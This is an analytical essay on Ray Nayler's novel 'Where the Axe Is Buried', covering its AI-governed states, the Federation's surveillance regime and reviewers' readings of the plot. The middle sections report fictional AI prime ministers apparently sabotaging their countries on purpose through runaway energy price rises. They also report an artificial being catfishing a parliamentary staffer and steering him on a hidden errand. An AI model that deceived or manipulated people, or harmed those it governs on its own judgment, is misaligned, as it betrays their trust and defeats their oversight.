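# Ray Nayler's novel Where the Axe Is Buried and its nations governed by AI prime ministers

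## The author, the world of the novel and its plot

*Where the Axe Is Buried* is a 2025 science fiction novel by the American and Canadian writer Ray Nayler. It is set in a near future in which most Western states have handed executive power to artificial intelligences called "Prime Ministers" (PMs). The Federation, to the east, is a Russia-like dictatorship whose President has stayed in office for decades by moving his mind from body to body. The story follows half a dozen people in London, the Federation and a small former Soviet republic as both systems of government collapse.

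### Ray Nayler and his aims

Nayler comes from Quebec, grew up in California and spent about two decades abroad, in Russia, Central Asia, the Caucasus, the Balkans and Vietnam. He worked in the Peace Corps, in international development and as a diplomat in the US Foreign Service. Fantasy Book Critic's *Book review* (2025) lists among his posts environment, science, technology and health officer at the US consulate in Ho Chi Minh City. "I've spent over a decade in authoritarian states," he told the journalist Alan Boyle in Cosmic Log's *Dictators weaponize new technologies in fact and fiction*.

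Two earlier books led up to *Where the Axe Is Buried*. Nayler's first novel, *The Mountain in the Sea* (2022), is about a society of intelligent octopuses off the coast of Vietnam, and his novella *The Tusks of Extinction* (2024) is about bringing back the woolly mammoth. In a reader review on the Goodreads page for the new novel's French edition, *Où repose la hache*, David Agranoff points out that Nayler had experimented with digital minds before he built a whole plot on them.

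MCD, an imprint of Farrar, Straus and Giroux, published *Where the Axe Is Buried* in the United States on 1 April 2025. Weidenfeld & Nicolson published the British hardback that August, and Hachette UK lists the paperback's publication date as 5 February 2026.

Nayler started from the question of how anyone fights an autocracy that uses technology as a weapon. He told Boyle that dictators now teach one another their methods and sell one another spying tools, and so have grown resistant to the protests that used to bring states down. A ruler who never gives up any power, and who will kill as many people as it takes to keep it, cannot lose it. Nayler wanted to find out how ordinary people might fight such a ruler anyway, though he does not claim to have the answer. He hopes readers will finish the book asking "What do I do?" and then talk to someone about it. He compares the novel to George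 Orwell's *1984*, as a warning and a mirror of the present, and says he would love his book to look extraordinarily naive in ten or twenty years.

In his acknowledgments, which Mark Yon quotes at length in SFFWorld's *WHERE THE AXE IS BURIED by Ray Nayler*, Nayler writes about authoritarianism "in its many forms", chiefly two. One is the dictator who clings to power for decades, bleeds his country and kills or jails whoever stands in his way. His religion or patriotism is a cheap mask that hides very little, and Nayler writes that "the question is not who he is— it is how to dislodge him." The other kind of oppression is harder to see. Invasive algorithms erode the value of citizenship, basic services shrink, and "bland technocratic pseudo-efficiencies" get people used to huge gaps in income and a narrower future. He adds that the "gig economy" is only another name for piecework. The book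 is dedicated to "anyone who has lost a country." Nayler says that his daughter's birth inspired it, and that he wants her to live in a world where authoritarian government is rare.

### The Union, the Federation and the Republic

Nayler gives each form of oppression its own bloc. In the Western bloc, the Union, most states have gone through "rationalization", the novel's word for replacing human leaders with an AI prime minister (PM). These states keep their parliaments, which approve what the PM proposes, and they are peaceful and moderately prosperous. Yon counts the United States as part of the Union, but Kirkus Reviews' *WHERE THE AXE IS BURIED* mentions a separate North American Union with its own tyrant, who stays mostly offstage.

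One man rules the Federation, and the novel never gives him or the country a real-world name. When his body wears out, doctors put his connectome, the full map of connections between the nerve cells of his brain, into a new body, and the state introduces him as a new President. In Pluralistic's *Ray Nayler's "Where the Axe Is Buried"* (2025), the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow describes how officials supply each new President with a family, old friends, teachers and political comrades who can vouch for his past, though nobody believes any of it.

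In the fourth chapter, the President's doctor recalls objecting that people would notice if a new leader talked and acted just like the last. Krotov, the head of the security services, replied that the state wanted a lie that people would see through at once, not a believable one. They would have to pretend to believe it, even to themselves, and the state wanted this because accepting a bad lie makes people accomplices. Nayler told Boyle that the President also stages coups against his own government so that the "new" man can admit past mistakes and promise to fix them. The population half knows this, and the ritual eases public pressure.

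Kirkus Reviews sees this figure as a stand-in for Vladimir Putin. Speculiction's *Review of Where the Axe Is Buried by Ray Nayler* (2025) calls him "Clone Trump", but that seems a poor fit for a country with onion domes, Lada cars and exile to the northern forest, or taiga.

The third state, the Republic, lies between the blocs and belongs to neither. Reading Reality's *A- #BookReview* (2025) describes it as a former Soviet republic. One Goodreads reviewer places it in Central Asia, while Dave Corby, in SFcrowsnest's *Where The Axe Is Buried by Ray Naylor (book review)*, puts it in Eastern Europe. Its PM is the first to go wrong.

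Reviewers mix these names up. Doctorow calls the dictatorship "the Republic", and Yon says a Prime Minister runs it. The chapter headings make the correct names clear. Nayler uses "Federation" for the chapters about the President and his subjects, and "Union" for the first chapter set in London.

### The plot

The novel has thirty-six short chapters in three books: "Observation Shadow", "The Children of Sarez" and "What the Wasps Know". Each chapter is named after the character or characters it follows. None follows Krotov, so readers know him only through the people who deal with him.

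Nayler's *Where the Axe Is Buried* (Czech edition, 2026) opens with Zoya Alekseyevna Velikanova, an old woman in her fifth year of exile, living in a cabin in the taiga with a robot that chops her wood and embroiders her curtains. She made her name as a naturalist, became a leader of the opposition and wrote *The Forever Argument*, a political book that airport bookshops in the West keep in stock but that the Federation punishes people with death for reading. She lost an eye to a police rubber bullet at a protest when she was young and now has a digital one. A stranger comes out of the birches carrying a device that hides her from machines, so Zoya can see her only with her human eye. Zoya assumes that the President has sent a killer, but the woman explains that the resistance needs Zoya again and, because it has no way to free her, has sent someone to copy her.

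Kirkus Reviews identifies the stranger as Lilia Vitalyevna Rybakova, the novel's other great mind. Nayler leaves the stranger unnamed in that scene and introduces Lilia in the next chapter, where she is living on parole in a Federation city. Lilia is a young computer scientist from the Federation who studied in London and made a life there with her boyfriend, Palmer. She flew home for two weeks to see her sick father, Vitaly, for what she expected to be the last time. Michael Grossberg, in *Ray Nayler's Where the Axe is Buried offers realistic cautionary tale* (2026), says the authorities detain her in London, but in the novel a hand falls on her shoulder as she steps off the plane in the Federation. The police break into her terminal, the novel's word for a phone, and find one forbidden thing, the chat app she uses to write to Palmer. They let her out on "conditional release", which confines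 her to a circle on the map that keeps shrinking.

Six months after leaving London, she comes home with a bag of flour and finds it crawling with what look like insects. They are tiny drones that push the flour into words. She reads that the bag holds a hiding device like the one Zoya's visitor carries, that a car is waiting opposite the playground and that she must leave that day. She does not know who sent the message. Saying goodbye to her father might give her away to the cameras, so she walks out while he sleeps.

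Palmer has spent those months in London going from one government office to another with her last messages, and nobody has listened. He works in a warehouse where software tells him when he may eat and use the toilet, and he never understood what Lilia did at the university. She left him two of her inventions, small metal boxes called dioramas, one showing his state of mind and the other hers. A woman finally offers to hear his story. When the scene in Lilia's box changes, he knows something has happened to her and immediately tells the woman, which may be the worst thing he could do. Marion Deeds, in Fantasy Literature's *Where the Axe is Buried by Ray Nayler*, identifies the woman as Elmira, an agent and assassin for one of several groups that want the invention. Publishers Weekly's *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2024) describes the hunt as a race between rival undergrounds. Palmer soon has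 to disappear as well.

Meanwhile the President is dying. He had his thinking sped up to three times the normal rate, and now everyone around him seems to him to move as if through jelly. Nikolai Agapov, his doctor and the only person allowed to touch him, notices a burst of blood in one eye, a white patch of skin running from the neck down the back, and a hand that misses a shirt button. He recognises these as signs that the body is rejecting the connectome inside it. Corby gives the President a week or two before he needs a new body.

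The Republic's part of the story follows Nurlan, a minor parliamentary staffer. The new PM keeps doubling energy prices, and Nurlan is trapped with colleagues and politicians in a government building while a crowd riots outside. His girlfriend, Hazal, whom he has never met, writes to him on his terminal and guides him through the building on a secret errand. He believes he is acting for freedom, but he is mistaken about both the errand and Hazal. M. L. Clark, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, calls Nurlan "catfished", lured by a false identity online, and the one luring him is not human. He loses Hazal because of what he does that day, and a disastrous change in the PMs follows.

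From there the trouble spreads to other countries, whose PMs begin to wreck the states they run. Crowds burn a parliament, power systems fail across Europe, and the North American Union cuts its communications with the rest of the world. In the Federation, Vitaly watches his social credit score, which determines what a citizen may do, drop to zero. He takes two painkillers, lies down fully dressed and waits for a knock at the door.

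Zoya, or a copy of her, wakes up without a body. Voices tell her that the woman she was has gone from the physical world, that she is a pattern of that woman, and that she will soon have a body again. The conspirators plan to give her the President's body, replacing the mind of the Federation's dictator with that of its most famous dissident. Everyone in the Federation has learned not to remark on changes in him. The conspirators also have a use for Lilia's work. A reader on the books.solarpunk.moe page for *Where the Axe Is Buried* describes a plot to replace the President with the help of a device that influences thoughts from a distance.

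The third book stays mostly in the Federation, and Zoya and Nikolai share two of its chapters. Nikolai, the doctor, has been a coward all his life and knows it. Clark writes that this self-knowledge spares him a worse punishment the one time he attempts something like bravery. According to Books That Slay's *Where the Axe is Buried Summary, Characters and Themes*, Krotov is ready to murder the President and install someone easier to control. That summary is anonymous and names Lilia as the author of the banned book, so its details may be unreliable. Kirkus Reviews calls Krotov a "bot", while the publisher's synopsis describes him only as head of the security services.

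### The ending

Grossberg, who gives the clearest account of the last pages, reports that both the Federation and the rationalized governments have fallen by the end. No new bloc replaces them. People try out small arrangements of their own, and one character speaks of "a thousand different ways of living together being tried out", which might turn out to be good. Books That Slay is the only source for the characters' individual fates. It says that Nurlan looks after old people left behind by the collapse, and that Vitaly wakes in a prison camp the guards have abandoned. Father and daughter share the final chapter.

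Reading Reality also describes a late twist in which a single human turns out to have been manipulating everyone, on every side. This person's motives stay uncertain and may have been to give humanity another chance or just to destroy everything. If this account is right, the dissidents and spies of the earlier chapters were unknowingly carrying out one person's plan, and it is hard to say who deserves credit for the new freedom.

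The same review says that the title's metaphor becomes clear at this point, as the systems come down, but does not explain it. In the novel's first sentence, an axe splits a log outside Zoya's cabin. Just before that sentence, Nayler places a passage on the creosote bush from Zoya's book. The bush is a desert plant that grows in rings where the roots of vanished Ice Age trees once reached down to water. Zoya writes that human systems are caught in dead patterns in the same way: "The tsar is dead. Long live the tsar." Grossberg reads the ending similarly, with the Federation fallen but the political and cultural soil it grew in still there.

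## The case for AI prime ministers and how their rule collapses

In the rationalized states that fall at the end of the novel, politicians and voters had accepted the AI prime ministers willingly, after what Deeds describes as centuries of struggle over resources, migration and how far individual freedom should give way to the common good. Nayler also gives the PMs a record in office good enough that Speculiction was unsure whether the novel was advocating AI dictators.

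### How a rationalized state works

A country rationalizes by handing its hardest decisions to a PM, which the group review blog Cannonball Read (2025) describes as custom-built. The PM works out a policy from all the available data. Doctorow mentions jobs programmes, monetary policy, environmental policy and other questions on which hardly any answer pleases everyone. Speculiction adds limits on energy use, food consumption and commerce. The PM then puts its proposals to parliament, which passes them because the remaining human politicians have agreed to respect the PM's decisions.

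In a passage that Agranoff copied out on Goodreads, the character George, speaking as one of the designers, says they built the PM to calculate human needs and "deconflict" them so that people can thrive. Deconflicting needs means finding a way to meet one group's needs without getting in the way of meeting another's.

The hope, as Reading Reality sums it up, is that an AI prime minister takes no bribes, has no hunger for power and never has to seek re-election. Corby writes that most people accept an AI prime minister's decisions because they know no biased politician made them. On this view, people can more easily bear a tax rise or a factory closure when the ruler who ordered it belongs to no party.

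Supporters also believe that the PMs find better policies. According to SciFi Mind's review, *Where the Axe Is Buried by Ray Nayler*, the PMs see solutions that human minds either cannot grasp or cannot carry out because of competing demands for power. Only seeing solutions that humans cannot grasp requires extraordinary intelligence. A government of ordinary ability could also keep to an unpopular climate policy for thirty years if nobody could vote it out, so some of the PMs' success may come from the lack of opposition rather than from AI.

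The AI prime ministers still achieve impressive results. Doctorow credits the rationalized countries with finally dealing with carbon emissions, extreme poverty and political instability. Corby reports stable economies, low unemployment and relatively equal opportunities. Grossberg adds sound infrastructure, humanely balanced budgets and less human trafficking.

George cites Greece as proof. When Greece rationalized, there were riots, and people died. But its PM got the country out of debt without gutting social services, and George says the economy is now "humming along." At the worst moment, the PM came within a single vote of being switched off in a secret session.

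George tells this as a success story, but it has awkward implications. Greek politicians could have removed their PM, so parliaments in these states seem to comply out of habit and trust rather than because the law forces them to. Greece also gave every later government a reason to wait out a riot. According to Reading Reality, the PMs have a mandate to serve humanity's long-term interests whatever happens in the short term. Once people believe that and remember Greece, they no longer take riots as evidence that the PM has made a mistake.

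### Life under the PMs

Grossberg concludes that life has grown worse for millions of people under every system in the book, including the PMs', and that Nayler rejects such social engineering because it leads to suffering and stagnation. Reading Reality similarly argues that the President and the PMs both entrench the existing order, although people in the West are confined more comfortably and their governments are much less likely to murder anyone. Clark thinks rationalization only repeats the old systems "in shinier packaging."

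The control is soft. Doctorow describes limits on social mobility, careers and how people spend their days that are less obvious than the Federation's but just as hard to escape. A character who comes to London from the Federation finds the cameras there a strange relief, because they are used to keep her safe and to work out how to sell her things, while those at home were used to find a reason to punish her.

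Palmer, Lilia's boyfriend, shows what this is like for someone with a poor job. The computers at his warehouse decide when he may eat or use the toilet, and they scold him for dawdling. In the third chapter, they also dock his pay if he arrives five minutes late, add 2.5 percent if he goes to the gym three times a week, and send him animated videos on how to walk faster, grip boxes more efficiently and "optimise" his movements. They make no allowance for his sore knee. Palmer expects that a corporation will one day buy the derelict part of London he is visiting, flatten it and build a logistics centre a hundred times the size of what stood there before, with automated shuttles to bring in workers like him.

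Palmer's diorama, the box in which Lilia's invention displays his state of mind, has shown an ant farm for days. He picks out one ant, a little paler in the thorax than the others, as himself. It follows the same paths and is just as busy, but now and then it stops and raises its head, as if to look or listen beyond the glass. The other ants jostle it until it moves on.

Language models write most of what he could watch, and the thousands of stories in these machine-made films all seem the same to him. He pays extra for a subscription to films certified as written and shot only by living people.

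The warehouse rules in this chapter appear to be the employer's, not the PM's. But Palmer has a job, so he counts towards the low unemployment that Corby reports. A government that measures and balances needs can apparently do very well by its own figures while a man asks a computer for permission to go to the toilet. Nayler complains about technocratic "pseudo-efficiencies" in his acknowledgments, which suggests that he had this kind of life in mind.

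### The energy crisis in the Republic

The Republic has only just installed its PM, according to The Quill to Live's *Where The Axe Is Buried – I Think I Lost It* (2025). The PM has hardly any record of its own, so people must trust it mostly because of what PMs have done elsewhere. Corby explains that people will probably carry out a PM's odd decisions because PMs have always proved right in the end.

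This one doubles the price of energy. Then it doubles the price again, and keeps going.

After n doublings, a price is 2ⁿ times its starting level. A household that used to pay 100 a month for heat and light would owe 3,200 after five doublings, 102,400 after ten and more than 100 million after twenty.

Reviewers disagree about how fast the price rises. Corby says it doubles every half hour, so the tenth doubling would come five hours after the crisis began. SciFi Mind says it doubles every few minutes; if that means five, the tenth doubling comes in less than an hour. Deeds describes one doubling, with a plan for the next already announced, which may be an earlier point in the same scene. The country is in ruins by nightfall at either speed, but the interval would determine how long the politicians had to meet and respond.

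A first or second doubling of the energy price might pass for a harsh conservation measure that a PM could defend with climate figures. The tenth cannot, because at a thousand times the old price nobody can pay for energy and people have none left to save.

No one stops the PM at the fourth doubling, or the sixth, because officials face only the next rise each time. The argument for waiting is as good as it was half an hour earlier, since other PMs have looked mad before and turned out to be right. George goes on defending the design. When someone asks whether the PM is meant to cause a revolution, he answers with the story of Greece. By then the politicians who might vote to switch the PM off are stuck in a government building with a mob outside.

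### Hazal and the cause of the collapse

Nurlan, the parliamentary staffer, is in the same building, following instructions from his girlfriend, Hazal, whom he knows only through messages that Corby calls warm and concerned. By the time he is well into his errand, the protest has become a riot.

Nurlan thinks he is acting for freedom, but Clark is less flattering about his motives. Nurlan does the most revolutionary thing in his life more or less by accident, without much political conviction, after a nonhuman being wins his trust. Hazal manages him much as a PM manages a country. She gives him instructions whose purpose he cannot see, and he follows them because he trusts her to mean well.

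The errand also wrecks his personal life, according to Deeds, who, like Clark, does not reveal who Hazal is. She is an artificial being who courts a parliamentary employee, guides him during the PM's crisis and is lost to him through the same act that changes the PMs, so she is probably part of their system and may even be the Republic's PM.

Reviewers explain the PMs' failure in three different ways. Some treat it as a malfunction. The publisher's synopsis, reproduced on books.solarpunk.moe, describes "an experimental artificial mind" that is malfunctioning, and a reader on the same page says the trouble spreads to other countries' PMs. The Quill to Live says the AI "seems to have gone mad."

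Others think the AI prime ministers cause the collapse on purpose. Doctorow writes that they "sabotage their states." Cannonball Read's reviewer writes that the AI in some countries seems to be forcing its own shutdown by deliberately pushing energy costs to an unsustainable level. Jamie, a Goodreads reviewer, wonders whether an AI tasked with improving human society might end itself for that reason, and finds the idea interesting but wishful.

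A third group of reviewers blames people. A Metaphorosis review on the book site Hardcover says both societies break down with substantial help from "shadowy but powerful cabals", and AudioFile's review of the audiobook says human political powers are "in large part responsible" for the chaos.

Malfunction is the weakest of these explanations. A program fault could double a price repeatedly, but it would not also win a lonely man's affection beforehand and then talk him through a building on the right day. The crisis looks like a malfunction to the crowd outside and to most of the people inside, and calling it one lets a synopsis avoid giving away the plot.

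Deliberate self-destruction fits the events much better. It also gives an unintended meaning to George's defence that the PM is doing what its designers built it to do. If they built it to make people thrive, and it has concluded that people will thrive only once they stop obeying it, then provoking a revolt is its job. Nayler said in an interview for Writer's Voice's *AI, Autocracy, and Afterlife* (2025) that dissatisfaction with things as they are is the engine that always undermines autocracy in the end. The PMs' good results had kept that dissatisfaction low, but a few hours of doubling prices are enough to rouse it.

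This does not rule out a human plot. The single manipulator revealed in the late twist could have steered the PMs or helped them towards their decision. The Hardcover reviewer found this twist a step too far and suspected that the pieces do not fully fit together, which seems a fair complaint. The PMs' fall looks planned, and a human has some part in it, but it is harder to say how much of the plan belongs to the machines.

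### Would people accept such rulers?

Some readers find the PMs implausible. Speculiction could not picture people accepting AI rulers as easily as they do in the novel. The reviewer grants that science fiction may extrapolate, but objects that Nayler spends only a handful of paragraphs on how humanity came to accept them, and takes much less care over how a whole society would react than over the humanity of his main characters. Brian Clegg, on Goodreads, calls both the PMs and the undying President "extremely unlikely", though he finds them useful for thinking about politics.

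Nayler told Boyle that the PMs are there to make the hard choices that politicians were "supposedly unwilling" to make. By saying "supposedly", he repeats the pitch for the PMs without vouching for it. The pitch has obvious appeal to politicians, who could stay in parliament and blame the PM for painful decisions. Voters who had watched one government after another fail to act on debt or the climate might like it too.

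Acceptance was not always easy, either. Greece had riots and deaths and came within one vote of giving up the system. That answers part of the objection but strengthens another part, because it is odd that most of Europe went on to adopt the system and trust it so completely after one of its showpieces nearly failed. George deals with the Greek crisis in a few sentences, and a chapter set among the people who lived through it might have persuaded more doubters.

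Another problem, according to Deeds, is that the politicians who chose AI were "maybe forgetting that AIs were ultimately programmed by humans." One of the insiders in the novel admits, in a passage quoted on Goodreads, that they had "mystified the public" with the idea that the machines were intelligent, perhaps even conscious, when they were only very advanced "statistical calculators" built to produce the kinds of solutions their makers needed.

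If that is true, the main argument for the PMs has a serious problem. Suppose a PM has to decide whether to raise the price of petrol. With good data, it might be able to predict how many people would lose their jobs because they could no longer afford to drive to work, and how many homes a cooler climate would save from flooding. But it can't work out from data alone how many lost jobs are worth one saved home. Somebody has to choose that number, or the method the PM uses to set it, and people will disagree about the choice for the same reasons they disagreed under human politicians. The PM's designers now have that argument among themselves, where voters can't hear it, instead of politicians having it in parliament.

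Zoya writes in her banned book, "There is no solution to disagreement. No technology that can overcome it." In his Goodreads review, Agranoff sees the AI prime ministers as the ideal of technology billionaires, who would no longer need to buy governments if they could program them.

Nayler's own opinion of AI is close to this. In the podcast with Boyle, he explains why he does not think AI agents will become evil overlords like the machines in *The Matrix*. He worries about what people do with the technology. He says that data about everyone is being consolidated and that a "funneling of choice-making" pushes people towards choices that benefit certain structures, which can be structures of power. He also recommends his short story "Muallim", about a robot teacher. When someone asks the robot whether it is conscious, it replies that this is the wrong question and that they should ask whether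 it is useful to them as a society.

Nayler likes the related idea of data sovereignty, which he found in Jer Thorp's book *Living in Data*. It holds that there should be rules about the use of data, including one that data about a community must benefit that community. The PMs would have met that rule for years, at least on the official figures. In the novel, people give the PMs power rather than the PMs seizing it, and if the self-destruction reading is right, the PMs later return it themselves.

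### AI in British government

The real British government also uses AI, though in milder ways than in Palmer's London. According to the New Statesman (2026), AI is already writing British laws. It also drafts emails between officials, summarises ministers' briefings and composes speeches for the House of Commons, and the Bank of England uses machine learning to inform its interest rate decisions. In the podcast episode *The UK Government's AI Obsession Is a Big Risk*, Paris Marx and Will Dunn discuss the use of chatbots to write laws without public consultation.

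A PM has far more power than any of these tools. It decides policy, and parliament approves it. British ministers can reject a draft or summary they dislike, and voters can vote the ministers out. The difference would shrink if ministers read only the summaries, since the software would then determine which facts they knew when they made decisions. The New Statesman points out that the underlying models come from the United States and China, so Britain does not control the technology on which its government has begun to rely. The novel's supporters of rationalization do not seem to worry about this problem.

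## Surveillance, resistance and free choice

Greek politicians could vote on whether to switch off their AI prime minister, but nobody in the Federation has had a say about the President for decades. The authorities also police much smaller choices, such as which shop a woman walks to or what she tells her father about going to church. Nayler told the podcaster Brett Benner, in *Ray Nayler, Where the Axe Is Buried*, that the novel grew out of books about western China, with its camps, social credit scores and pervasive surveillance. He wondered what such methods might turn into.

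### Lilia's thirty points

Nayler shows the system at work in the second chapter, just before Lilia finds the message in her flour. A guard in a grey uniform takes her to a booth attached to a grocery shop. The screens around his chair show people walking past, their faces framed in green. Lilia's frame is yellow and surrounded by earlier shots of her waiting at a crossing and walking along the pavement. On a map, a yellow dot marks her position just outside a bright circle.

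She protests that she always uses this shop and was there yesterday. The guard agrees, but says her circle has shrunk since then. He brings up her social credit score, where a red arrow marks a loss of thirty points for "positive influence on others". When she says she doesn't understand what she did, he shrugs and suggests that this may be the problem.

At home she works out a likely cause. Her father had said his hip hurt too much to stand through a church service, and she had told him, in three words, to stay home. At ten points a word, that would account for the thirty she lost. Saying nothing might have lost her fifteen points, or the same thirty. She decides she should have argued that he should go, while somehow letting him know she didn't mean it, and even that might not have been enough.

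Her new circle contains no food shops, so Vitaly, who is waiting for a hip replacement, will have to limp out for flour himself, if his own score allows it. The neighbours are unlikely to help, because nobody knows how the authorities would score the favour. Doctorow lists other penalties for a low score, including smaller rations, less medical care and social exclusion. The exclusion needs little enforcement, since everyone near a person in trouble has a reason to stay away.

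Lilia has no published list of offences to show her what she could get away with, so she must treat every remark as a possible offence, and she does most of the censoring herself. SciFi Mind praises the novel for capturing how people internalise control in this way to avoid physical repression. When the police arrest her, Lilia remembers a passage from *The Forever Argument* making the similar point that the state does not need to predict what people will do, because it is always with them and has already shaped the mistakes they will make.

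Exiles and international organisations estimate that half of the Federation's citizens are on conditional release, like Lilia. She thinks she can recognise them in the street by the way they watch their step and keep checking their terminals. They all drift to the edges of their circles, which reminds her of the polar bears she saw as a child, which had worn bare tracks in the grass along the boundary of their enclosure.

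### Choiceprint and the Birnam device

The novel has a fabric that makes a face unreadable to cameras, but it offers only limited protection because the authorities can also use choiceprint. According to Cosmic Log, choiceprint matches surveillance data to a person's expected routines, down to the energy drink he would buy at a convenience store. This is much harder to evade than face recognition because a fugitive would have to notice all his habits before he could hide them.

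The cameras in Lilia's flat also measure her pulse and the flow of blood under her skin. When the tiny drones spell out their message, she keeps her face blank, as she learned to do as a child, but she can't control her heartbeat. She has just learned that her circle has shrunk, and she counts on that news as an innocent explanation for her reaction. She opens the fridge and pretends to look inside.

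The Birnam device in the flour hides its owner by mapping the traces she leaves in the world and replacing them with the data that would exist if she were not there, much as the brain fills in the blind spot in each eye. Its name recalls Birnam Wood in *Macbeth*, where soldiers advance on a tyrant's castle behind cut branches. Possessing one is punishable by death. The device fools only machines, and the message warns Lilia that not all surveillance is electronic.

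### Krotov and the President's rule

Krotov runs this surveillance and arranges the sham elections that keep the President in office each time the President changes bodies. The President's current face resembles the last one closely enough to inspire some trust, but not so closely that it draws attention to what everyone knows. Krotov prefers a bad lie to a good one because it makes people accomplices, and because nobody can expose a lie that people saw through from the start, whereas anyone who tries hard enough can tear down a good cover story. He says that if the West accuses the Federation of lying, the Federation will accuse the West of lying and repeat its own lie, forever if necessary.

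According to SciFi Mind, power in the Federation is no longer tied to any ideology and has become an end in itself, and Krotov has no illusions about this. Nayler told Benner that everyone in the book except Krotov has a limited perspective to some extent. This makes Krotov very hard to argue with. He already knows what his country does, so a dissident can't embarrass him by showing him, as they could an official who believes he is serving his country.

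The system's main rule is never to yield power, and Doctorow writes that the regime has crushed every uprising by following it. Zoya traces this rule to Byzantium, where rulers blinded deposed emperors or confined them to monasteries to avoid killing them. She says this never worked, because a tyrant can't live in peace while his rival is alive.

By that reasoning the President should have killed Zoya years ago. He killed everyone she loved and everyone who fought beside her, but exiled her to the taiga, where she had made her first scientific expeditions, and forbade her to walk in the forest. The punishment was cruel and, for him, careless, since the resistance now wants to put her mind in his place.

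### Larry Ellison's remarks on surveillance

Doctorow sees in the novel two versions of a future promoted by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison. According to Doctorow, Ellison wants AI to observe, record and judge everyone continuously so that we are all on our "best behavior". Doctorow links to *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state* (Hetzner, 2024), which compares Ellison's vision to China's social credit system. Hetzner asked Oracle to clarify the vision but received no answer.

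Ellison did use the phrase. Oracle (2024) lists a roughly 75-minute question-and-answer session with him at its financial analyst meeting on 12 September 2024. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* prints long extracts, and much of what he says in them is about the police.

Ellison described body cameras that officers cannot really turn off. An officer may ask for two minutes of privacy to use the toilet, but the camera keeps recording, and a judge can order the recording opened. AI watches the video and alerts the sheriff or police chief when something goes wrong. He cited Memphis, where five officers had beaten a man to death, and said this could not happen if headquarters were watching. He said the police would be on their best behaviour, and so would citizens, because "we're constantly recording and reporting everything that's going on." He also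 wanted drones to follow fleeing cars and AI cameras to spot intruders in schools. Fortune (2025) also lists car dashboards and front doors as sources of the footage.

Doctorow quotes Ellison fairly but leaves out the police, who were Ellison's main example. Ellison also kept a judge and a police chief in his scheme, and he didn't propose scores or circles on a map. However, he offered the judge as a protection for officers and mentioned no protection for citizens when he went on to discuss them.

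Ellison may also be wrong that cameras are enough. 404 Media points out that researchers have found no consistent effect of body cameras on officers' behaviour, partly because many officers filmed committing brutality face no severe consequences. In the Federation, Lilia loses her grocery shop within a day of making a remark to her father. The cameras there change behaviour because punishment reliably follows. A government that bought Ellison's cameras would still have to decide whom to punish and for what.

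### Zoya's case for opposition

In the passage of *The Forever Argument* that Grossberg quotes, Zoya says that no technology can overcome disagreement and that there is "no leader that can repress it". There is only the argument, she says, and it never ends. Her claim applies to both the PMs, a technology for overcoming disagreement, and the President, a leader who represses it.

*The Professional Novel*, an essay about the book, quotes some of its lines on why people need opposition. One reads, "There is no cancer like the will, unopposed." In these lines, opposition keeps people honest and human, and any one of us would be a monster without it. Another reads, "Togetherness is not agreement: it is the collective act of resisting one another."

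The novel's defence of open debate is that opponents restrain each other, and that someone who is right needs restraining as much as someone who is wrong. On this view, even an AI prime minister with perfect policies would be dangerous. The argument would hold even if debate didn't help people find the truth or reach good decisions, which are the usual reasons for defending it.

Zoya applies the principle to herself. Her most urgent request, she writes, is "that someone write the book that counters this one." Her admirers have not heeded it. The woman who visits her cabin has read the book many times and recites from it, and says that everyone in the resistance has learned passages by heart. Zoya answers that she has forgotten more of it than she remembers. In a way she has become the critic she asked for, since she has lost her faith in writing and now sees it, in a line Strange Horizons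 quotes, as "nothing but empty words" that hide her own impotence.

*The Professional Novel* raises a serious objection by asking what the vaguely liberal, democratic and anarchist spirit of Nayler's book means and how it would work. One character wants to go back to what existed before the Federation and the PMs, "the eternal flow of argument". The essay asks whether that was ordinary politics as we have it now or Athenian democracy on an impossibly large scale. An argument also needs some common ground. People arguing over a tax, for example, have to accept the same parliament or the same count of votes, or they can't act on the result.

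Zoya's request for a rebuttal suggests a partial answer. People can take part in her argument without sharing her values, or even her belief in argument, as long as they let their opponents live and publish. The Federation does not meet this condition, because it kills people for reading her book.

The Union passes this test, but Palmer can spend months telling officials that Lilia has disappeared without getting anyone to act. The argument seems to need a second premise, that an objection must have some chance of changing what happens. The novel never states this premise, but Palmer's visits to those offices show why it is needed.

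The small communities at the end of the novel might offer another way out, because people who cannot agree can live apart and try different arrangements. But if two communities want the same river, somebody has to stop the stronger one from killing the weaker, and whoever has the power to do that begins to look like a state. Nayler told Benner that he is interested in arguments but not in resolution. Novels are good at exploring arguments without resolving them, but that does not answer the objection.

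### The dioramas

Zoya's argument assumes that people's opinions are their own. Lilia's invention threatens that assumption more than any police force could.

When Lilia brings the two boxes home to Palmer, she calls them a university project, a new interface that will eventually let people control a game by thought alone. They put on clumsy 3D-printed headsets and swallow a mild hallucinogen that helps the system link to their brains. Light fills Palmer's box and sharpens into a hillside with a willow, where a young man sits reading *The Little Prince*. In Lilia's, a man and a woman row a small boat on the Thames.

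Palmer asks how to play, and Lilia tells him it isn't a game. It shows what is inside him or, more exactly, a translation of it. When he asks where she is in his scene, she says she is the willow, the hill, the sky and the book.

The link still works months later, when Lilia is in the Federation. For weeks her box shows a girl pacing a clearing in front of trees packed too tightly for anyone to pass between. Palmer suspects that the connection has failed and the box is repeating an old recording. He can't know about the circles, but the scene accurately depicts her life inside one. It finally changes to show her sitting by a fire in the forest.

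According to Cosmic Log, the diorama can also push people towards a choice without their knowledge. Nayler told Benner that he would define freedom as choice, so for him any such steering limits freedom, whether the aim is obedience or selling a product. The Federation punishes Lilia for what she says, and Palmer's employer pays him extra to go to the gym. Both can at least feel the pressure and resent it, while a person influenced by a diorama would not notice any pressure to resent.

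### Inventing reasons

Nayler told the Cosmic Log podcast that the idea came from neuroscience. He wondered whether other people constantly change how we think without our knowing, and whether we then justify the change with a cover story. Split-brain experiments, one of which he describes in the novel, show that people do invent such stories.

The best-known example comes from Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux's book *The Integrated Mind* (1978). Surgeons had treated some patients with severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Each half sees the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people only the left half can speak. The researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to choose matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose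 a shovel.

The shovel matched the snow, but the half of his brain that could talk had not seen any snow. When they asked him why he had chosen the shovel, he said without hesitation that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. He had produced a reason that fitted what he could see, and he believed it.

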